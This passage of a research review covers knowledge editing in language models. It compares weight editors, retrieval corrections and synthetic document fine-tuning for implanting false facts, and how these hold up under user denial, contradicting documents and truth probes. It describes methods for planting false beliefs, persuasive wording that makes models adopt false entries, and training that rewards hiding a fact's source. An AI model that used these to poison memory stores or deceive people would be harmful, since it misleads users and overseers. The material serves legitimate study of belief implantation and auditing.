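Repeated denial sharply reduced the performance of ROME and MEMIT on Llama-2 but barely affected it on Llama-3 and Mistral, so how well an edit holds up depends on the model as well as the editor. The edit supplies a new answer, but the model's chat training largely determines how it responds to criticism. For example, suppose an edit makes the score for "yes" 3 points higher than the score for "no". If a user's denial lowers the score for "yes" by 5 points on one model and 1 point on another, the first model switches to "no" and the second still answers "yes", although the edit was equally strong in both.

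Llama-2 seems to be the first kind of model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that an unedited Llama-2 often changed correct answers to incorrect ones when asked to review them. The paper tested reasoning questions, where a review can introduce new mistakes, so its results are only a rough guide to how Llama-2 treats a simple fact.

The comparison between models is also flawed, because Huang and colleagues chose the facts for each model from its own errors, so the Llama-2 and Llama-3 curves describe different sets of edits. Using only facts that all three models got wrong would fix this. The same ten denials could then be tried on questions that each unedited model answers correctly, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. If Llama-2 changed these correct answers as quickly as its edited ones, the problem would be how it handles objections, and a better editor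 would do little to fix it.

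## Edited models given passages that support or contradict the edit

A web page or retrieved document can give a model a reason to change its answer, unlike a user who only repeats "you are wrong". In their study of surface compliance, Gu and colleagues tested how edited models respond to such text. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of three weight editors: AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that old facts hardly use; RLEdit, which trains its network on whole sequences of edits; and UltraEdit, which solves for the weight change from rescaled gradients. They then gave each edited model a passage and had it choose between the original and new answers from a list.

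### Four kinds of passage

One question asks who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The unedited model answers "Aubert", and the edit changes this to John Russell Hind, which is correct. The dataset also supplies a false alternative, Karl Ludwig Harding. Each passage is about 60 words long and belongs to one of four kinds:

| Passage | Content for 14 Irene | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| For the original answer | Credits Aubert, but describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope | The unedited Llama model |
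| For the new answer | Hind, a British astronomer, discovered the asteroid on May 19, 1851 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| For a third answer | The German astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding discovered it in 1851 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Irrelevant | Describes Glenternie House, an estate in the Scottish Borders | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

The unedited model wrote the nonsensical passage about Aubert. Gu and colleagues had it write background supporting its answer, gave it the passage to read, and kept the fact only if it then gave the same answer. The other kinds of passage were not tested on the model in this way. A separate language model checked that every passage supported the intended answer, or neither answer if the passage was meant to be irrelevant. People checked 100 samples and found its verdicts right for 98.

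The selection was meant to leave only facts for which the model reliably kept its original answer, but the unedited model still gave the new answer to 18.1% of the open questions.

### How far a passage moves the answer

The table gives the share of facts for which each model picked the new answer.

| Model | No passage | For the original answer | For the new answer | For a third answer | Irrelevant |
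|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% | 31.5% | 17.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 53.6% | above 64.6% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

AlphaEdit's weight change raised the share of the time the model picked the new answer from 33.7% to 79.4%. Giving the unedited model a passage supporting the new answer raised the share more, by 54.8 points. After reading a passage supporting the original answer, the edited model picked the new answer 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model did after reading the same passage. It would have done so about 60% of the time if the edit had kept its 45.7-point advantage.

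Gu and colleagues infer that editing weakens the model's original answer without making any new answer equally strong, so the model depends more on the prompt. The result fits that account, but the test also encourages the model to follow the passage. The model is told to answer using "the given information and your own knowledge", and the given information names Aubert.

Facts learned in ordinary training may hold up no better than edited ones when contradicted. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave unedited models sets of Wikidata facts, after replacing the facts that led to the answer with false versions. On questions the models could answer correctly without these sets, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B stayed right in 8.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 12.0%. The Llama model mostly declined to answer, and gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of cases. So the 5.9% for AlphaEdit isn't good evidence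 that an edited fact is weaker than other facts the model knows.

In the column for a third answer, the passage supports Harding, but even a model that fully believes it has to choose between Aubert and Hind. AlphaEdit's 53.6% therefore shows only that it leaned toward Hind. When Gu and colleagues added an option to be uncertain, edited models chose it much more often after reading such passages. They call this "cognitive deadlock", but choosing that option is reasonable when neither name matches the passage.

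Irrelevant passages roughly halved the unedited model's share, from 33.7% to 17.6%. The instructions list the original answer first, so some of the fall could come from a tendency to pick the first option when the passage doesn't help. Gu and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the average by only about 2 points, but they ran that check without passages. AlphaEdit held up far better. Gu and colleagues describe its share with irrelevant passages as distinctly higher than the 64.6% it reached after two further rounds of editing.

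The table covers all the facts, but the paper's graphs of the same test cover only those with surface compliance, where the edited model wrote the new answer but did not pick it from the list. With irrelevant passages, RLEdit and UltraEdit did slightly worse than the unedited model on those facts, but slightly better on all the facts. Gu and colleagues conclude from the graphs that a failed edit makes a model easier to distract. But the graphs leave out every edit that passed the list test, so they are bound to make the editors look worse.

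### Surface compliance

The gap between writing an answer and picking it differs greatly between the editors:

| Model | Writes the new answer | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

At least 30.6% of RLEdit's facts and 21.2% of UltraEdit's must show surface compliance. AlphaEdit's two totals nearly match, although individual facts could still be mismatched. The paper's general claim that standard tests severely overestimate editing therefore applies mainly to RLEdit and UltraEdit. Even their small lead over the unedited model on the list is uncertain, because the unedited model's average share was between 38% and 51% with three other wordings of the instructions.

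Gu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the new and original answers when the edited model reads the open question. The average difference in log-probability was 14.4 for AlphaEdit, 8.2 for RLEdit and 3.0 for UltraEdit. For a typical fact, RLEdit made the new answer about 3,500 times as likely as the original, but the model picked it from the list less than half the time.

The old memory may still be in place, as they argue. A simpler possibility is that the editing makes "John Russell Hind" likely after a certain question but doesn't train the model to connect that name with the letter B, which is the answer the list test requires. Asking the model to write out the name it has chosen would help separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with true-or-false questions, which also ask for a word other than the new answer.

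AlphaEdit did better, but its edits shifted the log-probability of unrelated answers by 6.3 on average, compared with 2.5 for UltraEdit. The edited model's scores on general benchmarks also fell steadily as the number of edits grew.

### Editing the same fact again

An editor may have to replace its own earlier edit, for example when a post changes hands twice. Gu and colleagues tested this in three rounds. The first changed each fact to the correct answer (Aubert to Hind), the second changed it to the false alternative (Hind to Harding), and the third changed it back. The table shows how often each model picked the current round's target when given no passage.

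| Editor | Hind | Harding | Hind again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The middle column is hard to compare with the others because Harding is a false answer and the paper doesn't report how often the unedited model would pick it. The outer columns are easier to compare because they have the same target. AlphaEdit lost 22.6 points between them, and Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to residue that conflicting edits leave in the weights.

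By the third round, however, each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000. The number of edits alone could explain some of the loss, and a control with 2,000 edits to other facts in between would show how much. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit held up for about 3,000 edits, which makes the conflict a more likely cause, but they used a more lenient test.

The results with passages further complicate the idea of residue. AlphaEdit's model picked Hind more often in the third round than in the first when it read a passage supporting the original answer (13.5% against 5.9%), the new answer (96.0% against 93.5%) or a third answer (60.8% against 53.6%). It picked Hind less often only when it read irrelevant passages or none. If repeated editing had simply weakened the new answer, the model should have picked Hind less often in every case.

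### When the old and new facts are both in the prompt

Gu and colleagues didn't test in-context editing, and they excluded memory editors because those store facts outside the weights. An equivalent test for an in-context or retrieval editor would put the new fact in the prompt beside a passage supporting the original answer. None of the comparisons described so far ran that test on IKE or SCR. The closest evidence comes from research on AI agents that store facts as they work and later retrieve both a fact and its correction.

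Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Their questions come from a benchmark of numbered statements in which a later statement replaces an earlier one. An early statement might name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one Thomas Kyd. The instructions explain the numbering and tell the model to ignore what it knows about the world. For each of 74 such questions, the model read four statements. In one condition, these were the new fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the old fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

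Without the old fact, both models answered every question correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B to 87.8%, and in all 50 errors the model gave the old answer. The old answer is often the true one, so the model's memory and the old statement point to the same name, as they do when someone objects to a false edit. The experiment can't show which of the two caused more of the errors. The same 74 questions were also used to develop the prompt, although both conditions used identical wording.

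A model can follow an outdated passage instead of a correction even when it has not memorized the outdated fact. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, used texts about invented people and projects, which no model could have seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact, along with a one-sentence correction. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time. When the correction was accompanied by 511 revisions to other facts, the model used it 9% of the time. The test included only questions the model answered correctly from a fully corrected text, so it was capable of the reasoning.

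The correction's wording strongly affected whether the model used it. When the correction repeated the question and then gave the "verified current finding", the model used it 92.4% of the time, but when Shepard put a false value into the same wording, the model adopted that value 87.7% of the time. A retrieval editor could use this wording to make its entries far more persuasive, and anyone able to add a false entry could do the same.

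A statement can still raise the odds of the old value after a brief, explicit correction. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement multiplied the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by between about 1.8 and 10, compared with a prompt in which Thursday was the day of a dinner.

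Where the old value appears also matters. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested dialogues in which a user changes a preference several times and later mentions an old one as no longer current. Moving this mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either position. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found instead that, when the prompt contained opposing documents, the earliest text had a disproportionate influence. It is too early to recommend putting the new fact first or last.

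When Qwen gave an outdated answer, a simple classifier applied to its final hidden state still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The update was therefore still represented in the model, even though it output the old value. Guo and colleagues trace this to attention, which gave the old values more weight when Qwen failed than when it answered correctly. Xie, Cao and colleagues likewise found that attention brings back the original answer in models edited with ROME, so in-context edits and weight edits may fail at a similar point.

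More recent models also make such errors when the history is long and complicated. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though both got all 40 right from a summary of the final state. Working through such a log is much harder than choosing between two versions of one fact, so these scores don't predict how the models would handle one edit and one opposing passage.

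Users may get no warning of the conflict. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible statements in long documents and found that models almost always gave one answer without signalling uncertainty.

### Evidence about facts that nobody edited

A model with edited weights can also draw on a store of documents. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether 1,000 CounterFact edits change how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct weighs documents about other facts. Anand used 174 unedited facts that the model had answered correctly and confidently under three different wordings. For each fact, Anand wrote one passage that agreed with the model and three that gave a different answer: a genuine update, a plain false claim, and an unsupported appeal to authority.

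The measure compares the two answers after the model has read question q and passage c:

M = log P(other answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

If the model gives the other answer a probability of 60% and the remembered one 15%, M is log 4, or about 1.4. A model that responds to each case separately should produce widely varying values of M. After editing, the values varied less, and on plain false claims their standard deviation fell by 36% with a cautiously tuned LoRA and by 38% with MEMIT. The average doesn't show this, partly because the LoRA edits made the model favor its remembered answers more, while MEMIT made it follow the passages more.

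Bunching would be harmless if the model were still most confident when it was right. To check this, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence, computed the error rate above every possible confidence cutoff, and averaged those rates. Suppose a model gets three of four decisions right, for an accuracy of 75%. If the wrong decision is its least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the wrong decision is its most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. The last column below shows how much this average rose. MMLU is a four-option test of general knowledge. A higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

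| Change to the weights | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

The MEMIT result is more convincing than the LoRA result, which Anand treats as the clearest because MMLU did not change at all. The LoRA edits tripled perplexity, and random noise that raised perplexity nearly as much did more than 80% as much harm. MEMIT barely raised perplexity but did more harm than that noise. Weaker noise, which lowered MMLU slightly more than MEMIT did, left the values of M much more spread out than MEMIT did.

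Another control trained each edit toward a different fact's answer. With 100 edits and a more aggressive LoRA, these scrambled edits reduced the spread as much as real ones, so the fine-tuning itself, not the facts, caused the reduction in that case. At 1,000 edits, the scrambled answers ruined the model, so the control couldn't show whether the same is true of the cautious LoRA. On Mistral-7B, the rise in average error with the cautious LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 when only the order of the edits changed.

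Anand then let the models answer freely with a real retriever, which returned one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for every question. The unedited model answered 59.2% of questions correctly. After 1,000 edits to other facts, accuracy fell to 47.1% with the cautious LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. Every model received the same documents, so the loss comes from how the edited models used them. Few real searches would return such contradictory documents, so the drop should be smaller in ordinary use.

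AlphaEdit reached only 2.9% in this test, but it had badly damaged the model, whose MMLU score of 27.5% is close to guessing. Anand estimated the directions to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to the damage. In other studies, Llama models still worked after similar numbers of AlphaEdit edits. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, so testing only the edited facts would not have revealed the damage.

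## Persuasive prompts, AlphaEdit and synthetic documents under sustained challenge

In Gu and colleagues' test, a single passage of about 60 words undid most of AlphaEdit's edits. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts with synthetic document fine-tuning, a much more intensive method that trains the model on tens of thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true.

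They measure belief depth. An implanted fact counts as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. "Belief" here means only doing well on these tests.

### Four grades of false fact

The experiment uses 24 facts in four grades of plausibility. Two of the grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

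| Grade | Number | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | News in the training text |
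| After the cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | Nothing in the training text |

The published list for the last group includes at least one true fact, the attacks of June 14, 2025, on the Minnesota lawmakers Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman. Slocum and colleagues built this group from surprising real events and false versions in which the events didn't occur, so the list may give the wrong version.

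Each fact comes with a multi-paragraph description of a world where it is true. The Kansas description includes a margin of 52% to 48%, high turnout in rural counties and a six-week abortion ban that followed. This detail partly answers the objection from Hase and colleagues that an edit doesn't specify what else should change.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

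Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (text that an operator puts before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible. The experimenters kept the one that did best when the model read both the true and the false description and had to choose between them.

AlphaEdit requires a subject, an old object and a new object, so a language model split the description into one-sentence claims and reworded each to fit that format. For example, one edit changed the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

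Synthetic document fine-tuning has three steps:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It writes the documents in full and revises each one once.
2. The experimenters put a short tag in front of each of 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
3. They train a LoRA adapter on the mixture to predict every token except the tag.

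The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model reads about 20 million tokens about one fact. Writing them cost about $80 per fact.

### Using the fact in other tasks

The tests of use involve the fact only indirectly. For the cake fact, a coding task might be to program a smart oven. A question about consequences deals with heat safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimation question deals with what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false or the true version of the fact better, and unclear replies didn't count.

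Prompted and fine-tuned models used most implanted facts in all three kinds of task, though they used egregious facts less often in the coding tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the implanted facts.

One subtle fact is that traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios, which a fictitious Dr. Elena Marconi is said to have discovered in 2018. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and fine-tuned models both recommended them and cited Marconi. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed both sides without mentioning the Fibonacci theory.

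The coding scores are harder to interpret than the others because the judge was told to mark a reply unclear whenever in doubt. Suppose 20 of 100 replies clearly use the false fact, 5 clearly use the true one and 75 are unclear. The score is then 20 out of 25, or 80%, although only a fifth of all replies clearly used the false fact. The unedited model also scored high on events after the cutoff, since the false versions already seemed plausible.

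Variety in the documents matters a great deal. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it had with varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing a passage didn't improve recall of its facts. A fact that appears in a recipe, a safety manual and an oven review becomes linked to more of the other information in the model than one that appears only in paraphrases of the same summary.

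*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a narrower effect, in which synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions but not its behaviour in downstream tasks. That experiment measured attitudes, which a model can easily leave out when doing a task, whereas an oven program has to include a temperature.

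### Instructions to doubt, critiques and debates

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in three ways. First, they told the model in a system prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Second, they had the model read a text stating the implanted fact, look for what was false in it and answer the question again. Third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns in a debate.

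The instruction to doubt lowered the fine-tuned models' scores only slightly but made prompted models abandon many of their facts. Asked about the Kansas vote after this instruction, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both answered, correctly, that voters had defeated it, although the AlphaEdit edit may never have taken effect.

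When asked to critique a text, fine-tuned models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was egregious. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false in someone else's text. The difference may arise because an open question about gravity prompts the model to recall only the trained formula, while a request to find an error also prompts it to recall its other knowledge of physics.

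Fine-tuned models also kept most of their facts in debate, and some tried to persuade the opponent, while prompted models often conceded. The published Kansas debate was not a very hard test, because the opponent mostly argued that such a narrow vote could hardly change the law at once, which is no reason to think the amendment failed. The fine-tuned model answered with details from its documents.

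More reasoning didn't help the models find the error either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the four methods they used to vary the length consistently weakened the implanted facts, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Ren and colleagues' GRACE edit, by contrast, failed as soon as the model began to reason about the name it had produced.

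Adding up to ten unrelated but provocative clauses to a question also had no clear effect on how well the fine-tuned facts held up, nor did asking the question in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

### Documents that contradict the fact

Detailed evidence weakened belief in the implanted facts much more than doubt or argument did. When Slocum and colleagues staged a web search that returned the full description of the true version, the fine-tuned models' belief in those facts fell substantially. The unedited model was just as easy to sway in the other direction. It adopted most of the false facts when the search returned the false description, although it had learned the true ones.

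The same description had the least effect in a system prompt and the most as a search result. In a user's message, it had more effect when the user sounded more certain.

A model that keeps a correct edit when it is simply denied, but gives it up when shown detailed evidence, is behaving almost as it should. But the models didn't check the source of the evidence, so a false web page could undo a correct edit as easily as a true page undid these false ones. The weakness that Gu and colleagues found in AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit therefore remains, to some degree, even after 20 million tokens of training.

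### How plausibility affects the result

Less plausible facts take more text to teach. The model usually learned facts of the two middle grades after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while its learning of egregious facts kept improving beyond that. Egregious facts also required more varied documents. One of them describes an invented programming practice called the "ignore below" comment. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model followed this practice in 80% of open-ended answers, compared with 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

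To predict how well a fact would take hold, Slocum and colleagues asked the unedited model questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it gave the false one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most of their scores. The model's rating of a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

Part of that 60% doesn't come from training. If the unedited model already gives the false option a high probability, the fact will score well even if the documents have no effect, as happened with events after the cutoff. Predicting the change in each score instead of its final level would better test whether plausible facts are easier to implant.

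Plausibility also determined whether warnings weakened the edits. In one variation, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened only the edits that implanted egregious facts, although the models, when asked, could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy.

One kind of warning did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false but told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model did not give the false facts, apparently because it had learned to pretend only when told to.

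### Whether the comparison is fair

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because a story about an election is hard to split into links between a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin. If the subject is only "the amendment", nothing ties the claim to Kansas. A longer subject fixes this, but a question that words the subject differently then produces a different key.

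Two details of the set-up may have worsened the results. Slocum and colleagues, like Anand, estimated the directions to protect from only 20,000 text samples. They also report in their appendix that they changed the first of the feed-forward layer's two matrices, although AlphaEdit's formula applies to the second. This may only be an error in the description.

AlphaEdit also received far less text than fine-tuning did, a list of short claims compared with 40,000 documents. To address this, Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim, but adding more did not consistently improve the results. Data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though rewordings of a claim are much less varied than documents that use it.

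A fairer test would implant simple facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, with both methods. AlphaEdit would probably do much better on the tests of use, which depend on the whole story, but perhaps not under challenge, since Gu et al. and Xie et al. found that it often reverted even on simple facts.

Prompting was tested more fairly, since the experimenters picked the best of 20 prompts for each fact. They also tried adding 20 worked exchanges, eight of which used the false fact, but this did no better than the best prompt. Still, the instruction to doubt is not an equivalent test for prompted and fine-tuned models. A prompted model can disregard the false fact's source because it is in the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has to identify the false fact among the many things it learned, with no clue from the instruction.

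All these challenges also use false facts, as most of Ma and colleagues' did. Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 true facts, but only to study hidden states. Running the same debates on the true facts would show how well real corrections made with this method hold up.

### Unwanted mentions of the fact

Training on so many documents about one subject makes a model bring it up too often. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model named the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. This is a failure of locality, but the usual tests would miss it because they only check whether answers to unrelated questions are still correct.

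The tag and the web texts are meant to prevent this. The tag precedes every synthetic document, so the model can learn to write about the subject only when it sees the tag. Together, the tag and the web texts greatly reduced unwanted mentions, but not quite to the level of the unedited model.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied the same problem in the model's hidden states, using five of the 24 facts. Training on fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text weakened the traces that training left there, but also affected how well it implanted the facts.

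### Evidence from hidden states

A model could learn to repeat a false statement while still representing it as false. To look for this, Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state h and compute

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w and the constant b came from 200 true and false statements about which broad category an entity belongs to, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. An implanted fact passed if the probe called the new answer true and the original answer false.

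Most facts passed the probe test after fine-tuning, except the most egregious ones, but most also passed after prompting. The model still abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, so passing is weak evidence that a fact will survive an objection. When the prompt included the instruction to doubt, the probe classified fewer prompted facts as true, while the results for fine-tuned facts changed less. The probe seems to detect what the model treats as true in its current context.

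In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on data that included the implanted facts, correctly labelled, leaving out one fact each time and testing the probe on it. Such a probe can use any direction in the hidden states that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

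If a probe flags an implanted fact, that doesn't prove the model represents the fact as false. When Slocum and colleagues broke down such a probe into simpler features, some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal or unsurprising a text sounds. The synthetic documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

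*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't make it easier to establish what a model believes. A fine-tuned model may still be playing a role, or hold the belief only in some contexts. Researchers have to rule out both possibilities, as they would for any other model.

### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

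Synthetic documents require a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would accept any fact, partly for use in safety audits.

Each training example consists of a system prompt with a false fact inside a special tag, followed by a synthetic document that treats the fact as true. The loss covers only the document. Training on many different facts can teach the model to treat whatever is in the tag as true. The user can then put a new fact in the tag and ask questions as usual. This is in-context editing with a model whose weights have been changed by training on other facts.

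The main training set had about 497,000 documents on 1,025 facts. Some examples used true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Others had an empty tag, no tag or an irrelevant fact, and taught the model to answer those questions as before.

On simple questions about facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 10 points.

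Every fact came with 100 documents, so runs with more facts also had more text. A smaller experiment suggests that the number of facts matters more than the amount of text. A model trained on 40 facts with 500 documents each (20,000 in all) reached only 32%, while one trained on 100 facts with 100 documents each (10,000 in all) had reached 65%. The two experiments used different test facts, so the comparison is rough.

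Sutradhar and Roger count a reply toward the belief rate only if it acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. A reply that begins "according to the provided facts" therefore fails, although it would be fine for someone correcting an outdated fact. In the smaller experiment, the untrained model followed the fact in 30% of replies but did so without naming the source in only 8%. The rule may not have applied to the main figures, because the appendix gives about 54% for replies without a citation after 100 facts, compared with 65% in the main results.

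Most test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On clearly false claims from two public datasets, the rate without citations was about 16% after training on 100 facts and about 60% after 4,000. The ability carries over to other sources, but this takes more training facts.

### Push-back against facts in the prompt

In the push-back test, the user first asks the model what it knows about a statement and whether the statement is accurate. The user then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references and demands a correction. The model passes if it asserts the fact at the start and still asserts it after both objections.

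The untrained Qwen3-8B passed in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. A model also failed if it called the statement false in its first reply, so the 0.6% doesn't mean that the untrained model almost always gave way. Ma and colleagues' test of IKE measures giving way better, because IKE had succeeded on nearly all direct prompts before the objections.

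Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact still did better under push-back and on questions that assumed the true version, such as one about Tom Hanks's upcoming films when the implanted fact was that he had retired from acting. Training a model to accept facts in its prompt therefore closes only part of the gap. The remaining failures were concentrated among egregious facts and events after the cutoff. The failures on later events are surprising, because the model knows nothing that contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model attributes the fact to the prompt because it has no knowledge of its own about these events.

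Training a model to accept facts in the tag did less damage to its general ability to tell real things from invented ones than training it on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The untrained model gave invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. This rose to 34.3% in models trained on a single fact and to 11.6% in the model trained to accept facts in the tag.

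### Whether in-context edits are inherently weak

The jump to 47% suggests that much of the weakness of facts in the prompt comes from how models learn to treat their prompts. If the weakness came simply from being in the prompt, training on other facts should not have helped. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to rank a line in the system prompt above a later objection from the user. Sutradhar and Roger's training teaches the model to give text in the tag a special status, and the model continues to do so under pressure.

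The reinforcement learning results support this less well. In that stage, a judge rewarded the model for replies that treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag, which is almost exactly how the paper measures belief. A model could earn the reward by treating the fact as knowledge or by learning to hide where the fact came from, and either would raise the belief rate. The 47% was measured before this stage, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly. But the documents in the earlier stage also never mention the tag, so even that model may only have learned to continue text as if the fact were true.

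To get around this problem, Sutradhar and Roger examined hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an intermediate state is leading toward. They counted how many of the ten most likely words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the tag, the untrained model averaged 0.534 such words. The trained model averaged 0.013, about the same as for a true fact, so it seems not to detect the conflict.

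However, these readings don't predict which facts will last. Before reinforcement learning, facts with fewer of these words were no more likely to survive push-back (correlation 0.03). The training also reduced these words for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have made the model less sensitive to falsehoods in system prompts generally.

Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed about 90% of the facts in the tag, but in at most 20% of replies did it do so without citing the prompt. It evidently kept track of where the facts came from. This doesn't make its answers wrong, but it may make the model more likely to drop a fact when a user objects.

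Greater resistance can also make a model persist in an error. In one published conversation, the tag gave Netflix's founding year as 1998, a year too late. The trained Qwen3-8B called the statement accurate and did so again after each of the user's two justified objections.
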